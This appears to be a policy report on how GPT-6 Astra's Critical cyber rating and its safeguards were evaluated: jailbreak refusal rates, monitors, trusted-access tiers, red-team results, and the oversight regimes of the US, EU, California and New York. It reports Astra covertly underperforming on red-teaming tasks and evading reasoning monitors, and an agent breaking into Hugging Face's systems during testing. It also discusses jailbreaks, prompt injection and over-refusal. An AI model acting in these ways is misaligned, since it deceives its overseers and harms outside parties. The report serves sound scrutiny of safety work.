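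*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, says an evaluation should assess the risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Anthropic's draft severity scale applies similar reasoning to individual jailbreaks. For a hosted model, this means testing the safeguards on tasks that the best downloadable model can't do. Such tasks exist because open-weight models still trail closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

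Tests that use older, easier requests are a reasonable check on whether safeguards work, but the newest skills may be harder to block. A request for ransomware is easy to recognize, while a long exploit-development job can look like ordinary programming for most of its length. Neither FAR.AI's chat questions nor Scale's single messages come close to testing a job like that.

Switching to an open-weight model also has drawbacks for the attacker, who has to run a large model or pay somebody who does, and accept weaker help. The 832 people or groups whose accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had open-weight models available and used Claude anyway, at least until the ban. A hosted service also gives its developer a chance to notice an attack in progress, which nobody has once the model runs on the attacker's own machines. No refusal test measures how many banned users carry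 on with a downloaded model or how much worse they do with it, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

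## GPT-6 Astra: evidence for releasing a model rated Critical

FAR.AI tests models that are already on sale. A developer has to judge its safeguards before a model goes on sale, mostly from evidence it collects itself. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 produced the fullest public record so far of how a developer made that judgement for a model above its highest cyber threshold.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it said that it had rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. Two days later it released Astra to a limited set of organisations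 and planned to extend access to paying customers within days. OpenAI published the system card the same day as the release, so the public could not examine most of the evidence beforehand.

### The Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

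OpenAI doesn't specify which condition Astra met. It says it gave the rating because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That matches the zero-day condition, as does most of the evidence OpenAI published.

### A perfect score on old flaws

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A program checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, up to running any code the attacker chooses. The tiers are useful because, as Anthropic points out, a proof of concept shows only that someone can reproduce a flaw, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

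The score uses the best of five attempts at each flaw, so a model that succeeded only half the time would still have a 97% chance of full credit for any one flaw. The 100% score therefore shows that Astra could exploit all 41 flaws, but not that it does so reliably.

OpenAI also suspects contamination, meaning that the training data included material that helps with the test. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different known flaw in V8 that it recalled from training. Either flaw would be useful to an attacker, but only the assigned one tests whether the model can develop an exploit on its own.

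OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. An appendix added to the system card on 22 September gives Astra 31.5%, without explaining the difference. Sol's 5.5% is too low because the model ran into a limit of 300 turns. It scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored about three to seven times as high as Sol, depending on which figures one compares.

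The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the original score. The newer version includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may not allow a full exploit under the test's constraints, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The 39% also seems to be an average over attempts rather than the best result, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. But the newer score is much better evidence of how Astra handles an unfamiliar flaw. Astra also discovered two zero-days during this test, which it can hardly have memorised, and used them in its exploits.

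SRE-Bench avoids contamination in another way, by using privately written programs. Models must work out what the programs do without seeing their source code. Astra solved 88.0% of these tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. Both tests that OpenAI chose to guard against memorisation therefore show a large improvement.

### A browser and an operating system

OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could find new flaws in hardened systems, which benchmarks on known flaws can't establish. They gave it the source code of widely used, hardened software, some standard research tools and one instruction to compromise the target. Up to 64 copies of the model could work in parallel, with web access. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

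After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and use one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

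These results come closest to what the zero-day condition describes, although they cover only two targets, not "many". A person also had to intervene slightly, by noticing that the first browser build was the wrong one and setting a new goal. OpenAI says its experts supervised several evaluations of this kind but describes only two, so readers can't tell whether Astra failed at any others.

OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers. Once the maintainers have released fixes, OpenAI could publish the product names and configurations it has withheld so that others can confirm this part of the evidence.

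### Irregular's 226 challenges

Irregular, the security firm that also helped build AISI's hacking puzzles, tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access. Its main suite, FrontierCyber, sets goals on real, current software and hardware and plants no flaws for the model to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates, with the counts for the last two rows filled out from OpenAI's system card:

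| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The overall improvement is far too large to be chance. The difficulty labels are less convincing, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than the medium ones. Seven elite challenges are too few to show much, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still have about a 6% chance of solving none.

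Astra's successes included zero-days in a browser, a mobile phone and a widely used database system. Irregular described them only in general terms because the flaws may still be present in systems people use. In its own report, Irregular adds that the browser's content sandbox was turned off for the test, a detail OpenAI's summary leaves out. A complete attack on an ordinary user would also have needed a way past the sandbox.

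Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios, and Astra solved nine of them at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra was hardly better than Sol at evasion, averaging 52% to Sol's 51%. Evasion matters because defenders are usually more likely to stop an attack they can see.

Irregular concluded that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with the Critical threshold, which is defined by hardened targets, and with OpenAI's own success against two of them. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI may have given the model more time and more parallel copies. Neither company publishes a definition that would resolve the discrepancy.

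For safety, though, a mistaken "Critical" is better than a mistaken "High", which would have justified releasing Astra with weaker protections. A mistaken "Critical" takes up OpenAI's time and annoys some customers. AISI's December result on its Zero Energy range later supported the rating. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

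### What the safeguards are for

Having called the model Critical, OpenAI had to show that the public could have it anyway. OpenAI built its case around three catastrophes that an attacker might try to cause with Astra's help:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system;
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure;
- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

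For each, it considered whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It covered well-resourced attackers as well as small operations, whereas many company frameworks concentrate on novices. It also judged whole campaigns, across sessions and accounts, instead of single answers.

This threat model is sensible, but the published tests don't fully address it. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the safeguards would delay an attacker in any of the three scenarios. Clymer and colleagues designed a calculation to produce that kind of estimate, but readers of the Astra card would have to guess almost every input.

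OpenAI also planned for the danger that Astra might attack something without being asked. The company added a separate monitor for such attacks after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The monitor can pause a task, but it runs alongside the agent's work, so harm can occur before the pause.

### What 91.5% covers

The model's own refusals are the safeguard layer with the most published numbers. The best known is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a fixed set of attacks against the model alone. The 95% intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, which suggests a set of about 400 attacks.

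The comparison favors Astra because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier OpenAI models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. Astra's training had also included attacks by some of the same attackers. To check that Astra could resist unfamiliar attackers too, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. This is good practice, but the published cyber figure combines the two halves, and a separate figure for the unfamiliar attacker would be more informative.

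Astra and Sol follow OpenAI's cyber policy about equally well on requests that don't involve a jailbreak. Astra's average safety score was 0.970 on chats drawn from real use, slightly below Sol's 0.983. On realistic tasks in which the model acts by itself, Astra scored 0.997, slightly above Sol's 0.985. Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore mainly in resisting jailbreaks.

A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released later in September, scored 87.5% on the same cyber attacks, well above the more capable GPT-6 Sol at 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors across general safety tests, so over-refusal probably explains less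 of Astra's score.

### Ten attempts instead of one

If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 26. The 59% follows from the 41% chance of ten refusals in a row, worked out earlier.

That assumption is unrealistic. Suppose that about 34 of 400 attacks always work on Astra and the others never do. Anyone who has one of the 34 would then get help every time, and repeating any other attack ten times would achieve nothing. Attackers also learn from refusals and tell each other what works, which makes the calculation too optimistic about the model. It may be too pessimistic about the product, because an attacker who fails repeatedly may lose the account before the tenth attempt.

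OpenAI's multi-turn test measures repeated attempts directly, so it does not need to assume that they are independent. Automated attackers converse with the model, read its answers and change their approach, and the model fails if any attempt within the attacker's budget succeeds. If later attempts benefit from earlier ones, or if they all fail for the same reason, the measured pass rate already reflects it.

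OpenAI plots the pass rate against the budget and reports that Astra improves on earlier models, against attackers quite different from those the model trained on. OpenAI doesn't state a pass rate for any particular budget in the text, so the 91.5% became the headline figure, even though the curve better reflects what a determined attacker would experience. The curve covers only the attackers OpenAI built and the budgets it tried, and it leaves out the product's other safeguards.

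Gray Swan, the testing company, measured prompt injection, a different threat in which hostile text on a web page or in an email takes control of an AI agent. Attackers who had 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If those 15 attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success. Because this 8.5% covers 15 attempts, it describes a very different level of resistance from the other 8.5% in OpenAI's card.

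### Monitors and accounts

An attack that gets past Astra's refusals still has to get past the two-stage monitor described earlier, in which a slower model checks flagged responses against OpenAI's list of threats. For people outside the trusted-access programme, the monitor also blocks some defensive work, such as using AI agents to search for flaws on a large scale and developing chained exploits.

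The reasoning monitor improved less than the model did. OpenAI describes the monitor's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's, as it did for GPT-5.6. Because the monitor now guards a much more dangerous model, the same miss rate would do more damage. This may matter less if Astra's refusals leave fewer attacks for the monitor to catch, but that depends on whether the two layers miss the same attacks, which can't be determined from OpenAI's separate scores.

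The next safeguard is account enforcement. When an account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes people review it more closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI can make Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The monitor also covers more of these users' activity, which should help against people who split an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

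In principle, enforcement solves the problem of repeated attempts by limiting how many an attacker gets. OpenAI keeps its enforcement thresholds private, as it did for GPT-5.6. It could keep them private and still report how far red-teamers got before losing their accounts, but the card includes no such result.

Apps built on OpenAI's models create another difficulty, because many people may use Astra through one company's account. The company can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI describes this as optional and doesn't report how many companies do it.

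### Daybreak

Astra's default safeguards block much legitimate security work. At launch, the public version reviewed code and wrote patches but refused to create proof-of-concept exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get the advanced features first. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for defenders.

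OpenAI measured Astra's completion rates for several kinds of work, both by default and in the Daybreak Blue tier. Blue raised the rate for red-teaming tasks from 7.4% to 76.9%, in addition to the rise to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits. With Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. However, it fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests on which GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model described earlier, had reached 95.0%. The tier therefore allows a specific range of defensive work but still blocks most of the more aggressive requests.

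These figures show that the access tiers behave differently, as OpenAI intended, but not that attackers stay out of Blue. An impostor who passed the identity check, or a thief with a member's password, would get the same 92% as a legitimate member without a jailbreak. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and restricts high-risk organisations and places, which should make both kinds of entry harder. It reports no results from tests in which people tried to get in under false pretences, although Clymer and colleagues made such a test part of their safety case.

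OpenAI notes in a caption in its 1 September announcement that the Astra results it shows reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. This makes the gap more important because, if those results include the ones for exploit development, a Blue account gives its holder a large part of the skill that earned the model its Critical rating.

### What the red teams found

All these layers work together in the product, so the most relevant tests attack them together. OpenAI did this by repeating old jailbreaks to see whether any worked again (regression testing), trying systematic variations on them, and searching for entirely new ones.

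Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations on them produced what OpenAI calls a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The result for the variations is more valuable because a developer can block a reported attack without fixing the weakness behind it, as the repairs to GPT-5.6 showed. The search for new techniques did find more jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

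OpenAI doesn't report how many new jailbreaks it found, how much help they gave or how often they worked after the repairs. For GPT-5.6, it published one attack's success rate before and after the repairs. OpenAI writes that it is still testing Astra's repairs against new and adapted attacks, so it released the model before finishing that work.

One part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the 700,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6. OpenAI says the 200,000 figure is partial, counts only the computing used by the model under attack, and understates the effort because its attackers have become more efficient. If so, the two figures can't show whether OpenAI searched harder this time.

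### A jailbreak that qualifies

Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, also attacked the safeguards. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria.

To meet the criteria, a jailbreak must unlock enough of the behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid (the company calls this coverage gain) and leave the model with enough of its skill. If a jailbreak meets the first requirement, testers check how much skill the model loses while jailbroken. For cyber, they run the jailbroken model on a few ExploitBench tasks and then, if the jailbreak looks serious, on the whole benchmark.

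A jailbreak that gets Astra to explain a single forbidden technique very well might fail on coverage, and one that gets it to attempt every forbidden task would fail on capability if the code never worked. If testers found only these two, OpenAI could truthfully report that nobody had found a qualifying jailbreak. The public can't tell how close anyone came, because OpenAI doesn't publish the pass mark for coverage or capability, the number of lesser findings, or how long the four organisations spent testing.

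Both criteria make sense for ranking jailbreaks, but they fit the threat model imperfectly. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the card that a narrow failure can matter if it enables an important step towards severe harm, and a coverage requirement could exclude such a failure. ExploitBench also tests only one browser engine, whereas two of the three catastrophes concern infrastructure and banks. A jailbroken model could still be good at moving through a bank's network but poor at browser exploits.

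OpenAI's own staff found working bypasses and the four outside organisations didn't, probably in part because the staff had more access. "No qualifying jailbreak" therefore means only that these four organisations didn't find one in the time they had.

The card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't mention AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Those jailbreaks were the strongest earlier evidence against OpenAI's safeguards. AISI's reported work on Astra, the most dangerous model, examined whether people can follow and monitor its reasoning. AISI could not complete the part where the model acts by itself, and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. If AISI also attacked Astra's cyber safeguards before launch, OpenAI didn't publish the result.

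### A model that holds back

Developers increasingly use AI models to test other models, so a failed search for weaknesses is informative only if the testing model performed as well as it could. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

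This doesn't necessarily undermine the September results. OpenAI names another system, GPT-Red, among its automated attackers and doesn't indicate that Astra took part. But if a developer relied on Astra to test the next model's safeguards and it reported no weaknesses, that could mean there were few to find or that Astra hadn't searched thoroughly.

In a test described in the system card, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Hiding skill can't make a rating too high, so this problem doesn't weaken the case for Astra's Critical rating. It is a bigger concern for any future model that scores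 just below a threshold.

### The public summary and the private report

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group used the unpublished Safeguards Report to make a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The table separates what outsiders can check from what they have to take on trust.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What rests on OpenAI's word |
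|---|---|---|
| Astra is dangerous without safeguards | Irregular's own report, AISI's later range test, and the reported flaws once their details are public | The attacks on the unnamed browser and operating system |
| The model refuses most jailbreaks | How the public product responds to their own attacks | The 91.5%, which needs the private set of attacks and the model without its other safeguards |
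| The monitor and account checks stop what gets through | Some of the blocks they run into themselves | The threat list, the enforcement thresholds and how quickly OpenAI acts |
| Red teams found no qualifying jailbreak | Very little unless the four organisations publish | The pass marks, the logs and the lesser findings |
| The remaining risk is low enough | Only the public summary | The Safeguards Report and the reasons for the final decision |

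The evidence is strongest for the claim that Astra is dangerous and weakest for the claim that its release was acceptable. OpenAI's stated standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it doesn't publish what level of risk would count as sufficient or what test result would have stopped the launch. The advisory group may have had clear criteria and good reasons for its decision, but outsiders can't examine them.

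Outsiders who agree to confidentiality could still review the full report, as AISI recommends. OpenAI shared its secret biology threat scenarios with selected third parties for feedback, but it reports no similar review of the cyber case.

### What changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI was more cautious with its next specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced the model, which is trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it is based on Astra and went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a more restricted tier. By OpenAI's count, it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main safeguard, like Mythos Preview's, is the choice of who gets access.

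On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity. Eight weeks earlier, in September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper alternative to Astra, only High. The safeguards now have to prevent misuse of two Critical models instead of one.

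OpenAI's new *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations that inform the Critical cyber rating and those that are only informational in separate sections. The September card did not specify how much weight the contaminated ExploitBench score carried relative to the two expert-led attacks. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, so the new card also covers threats from that ability, as the contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows.

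Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, an outside test found a fault in one layer of its safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received several versions of the model on 26 October. With the classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of dangerous DNA orders, whereas the original Astra had refused them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI was told of this and supplied a new version, which refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

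That result concerns biology, but it bears on how long the September cyber evidence stays valid. A model's trained refusals can get much worse from one version to the next while the complete product looks unchanged, because another layer blocks what the model no longer refuses. The 91.5% applies to the September version of Astra, and OpenAI has to measure it again for each later model with that name.

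## Who may check the evidence: governments, laws and auditors

OpenAI based its decision to release GPT-6 Astra on a Safeguards Report that the public can't read. An outsider who wants to check such a report, or the product it describes, needs the company's permission or a legal right to do so, enough access to run serious tests, and enough independence to report a result the company won't like.

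The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more access than most testers, but no law entitles it to any. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that neither company would give AISI its new models to test. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. AISI did later test GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range and published the results two weeks after the model's release, so OpenAI did not withhold access permanently. But a tester that depends on companies' invitations can lose access, which gives it a reason not to annoy them.

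### The American order of 2 June

Federal testing in the United States also depends on the developer's consent. It is based on an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order on Claude Fable 5. The 2 June order gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

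The other was a voluntary framework, which officials had to design with the developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Those 30 days come before the partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does, and the developer may well change the safeguards in between. AISI could not verify OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 because of a fault in the version it received, and American officials could likewise test safeguards that are never used outside the test.

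### A rulebook for participants only

The framework was ready on time. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Reuters, 3 August 2026) reported that the official gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

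The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked, among other things, in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models even when their developers want AISI to test them.

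Most of what is known about the contents comes from people who attended the briefings or spoke to those who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a covered model has to be closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review in high-security environments that log access in detail. The developer's own employees would reportedly face limits on using the model during the review.

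Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that open models would be exempt. This is an odd gap for a programme about hacking, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after a bad result, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. However, the developers that worry US officials most are Chinese, and they would have little reason to volunteer for testing.

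### Hacking ability or safeguards

The June order refers only to what models can do. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the finished tests as a way to gauge offensive capabilities. If the tests measure nothing else, they cover the subject on which outsiders already have the best evidence. OpenAI itself rated Astra Critical, and AISI's range test supported the rating. A classified score that agreed would add little, and it would not show whether a criminal with an ordinary account could use those capabilities.

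The framework may also cover safeguards. Nolan reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which would make little sense if they planned to test only the underlying model. The government has tested safeguards before, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) retested Fable 5. But Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* notes that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for national security tests. Nobody outside the process can tell which kind of test the framework involves.

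### What follows a bad result

Officially, a high score requires no action and carries no penalty under the order, which expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created such a system this way because the order invokes no statute that would allow it, and courts would quickly stop any attempt.

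But the government has other powers. The export order on Fable 5 used trade rules, so the promise in the June order did not prevent it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps and the secret framework amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is highly critical of Trump, cites a July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

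Both episodes came before the framework was finished, and OpenAI agreed to the request, so "licensing" may be too strong a word. But the critics come from more than one side. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

A developer that doesn't know which result would lead to an export order can't design its safeguards to meet the standard. It can only try to reassure officials, and a model released on that basis hasn't passed any test that outsiders could check.

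### The testing centre that stopped publishing

In the spring, CAISI seemed the obvious agency to do this work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department, of which CAISI is part, had signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and was the government's main contact for companies on testing.

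A month later the June order gave the key decision to the NSA. Three other departments led the design of the framework, and Commerce had only a consulting role. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

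The pause had not ended by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the centre has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

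These changes were easy to make because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains, no law sets out the centre's responsibilities. The article also warns that more money might not give the centre the authority to do its job.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has a much stronger legal right to check. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents.

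The Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition covers both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage attacks can do, so it includes novices and experts. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

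METR (2025), the non-profit that AISI asked to review its July incident, wrote an example safety framework that a company might adopt, based mainly on this chapter. In it, a hypothetical developer identifies and analyses its risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. Under the code, a developer that relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable must also test whether attackers can get around them, for example with jailbreaks. The European rules therefore cover both assessing risks and testing safeguards, whereas the American order mentions only one of these.

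The developer puts its evidence in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must give the reasons for releasing the model and include any reports by outside evaluators. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version first. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive details. So the reasoning in a document like OpenAI's Safeguards Report should reach the AI Office, though not the public.

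### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent evaluators. The code says these evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where one exists, and technical information such as earlier test results. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI's reported work on Fable 5's launch safeguards took a few hours and then about two more days.

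Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer shows this partly through scores on relevant benchmarks that are no higher than the older model's. Astra could hardly have qualified, because it scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tests, but a cheaper model in the same family might.

The other exception applies when a developer has looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set requirements that hardly anybody meets, and only the AI Office could object.

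### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office could not fine anybody for the first year. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, reports that they took effect then.

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

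The Commission can insist on access to a model and choose who tests it. No other body in this report has a comparable combination of rights, though AISI can ask for a model with its safeguards off. Using this power well depends on the Commission's staff, because testing a Critical model takes specialists like those who build cyber ranges and jailbreak classifiers. A detailed Model Report is of limited use if the officials who receive it can't tell a strong test from a weak one.

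The Act also leaves a gap in how findings are made public. An investigation could find that a company's safeguards were weak, and customers might learn of it only if the Commission chose to announce a measure or a fine.

### California's duty to keep promises

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on publication instead of inspection. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

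Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must include how the company uses outsiders to assess the risks and the measures against them. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

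The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits cyber misuse badly. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't clearly cover an attack that a criminal directs personally, using a jailbroken model as an expert assistant. A universal jailbreak found in testing also isn't a critical safety incident, since nobody has been harmed, so California would not have learned of AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 through the incident reports.

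The duty to follow a published framework matters more here, because the large developers' frameworks do cover cyber misuse. But an outsider will often struggle to tell whether a company has followed its framework. For example, a rival lab's employee who suspects that Astra's safeguards fall short of OpenAI's own standard would have no published pass mark to compare them with, and OpenAI's reasons for the release are in the private report. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect security and trade secrets. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so the Attorney General could obtain it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

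The law may even give companies a reason to be vague. A company that added a measurable target of the kind Stelling and colleagues looked for and did not find would give the Attorney General an easy way to prove a violation, while one that promised "robust" safeguards would have little to fear.

### New York, and a possible federal override

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, with some stricter terms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

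A dedicated office could make more difference than the higher fines. In California, someone has to persuade the Attorney General's lawyers that a company has broken a framework the lawyers may never have read. An office that reads these frameworks all year could learn to compare different companies' safeguards.

Congress could still override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state laws on AI. Enterprise DNA later reported that a bill with a three-year moratorium on conflicting state laws had stalled in the House.

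### A promise of outside audits

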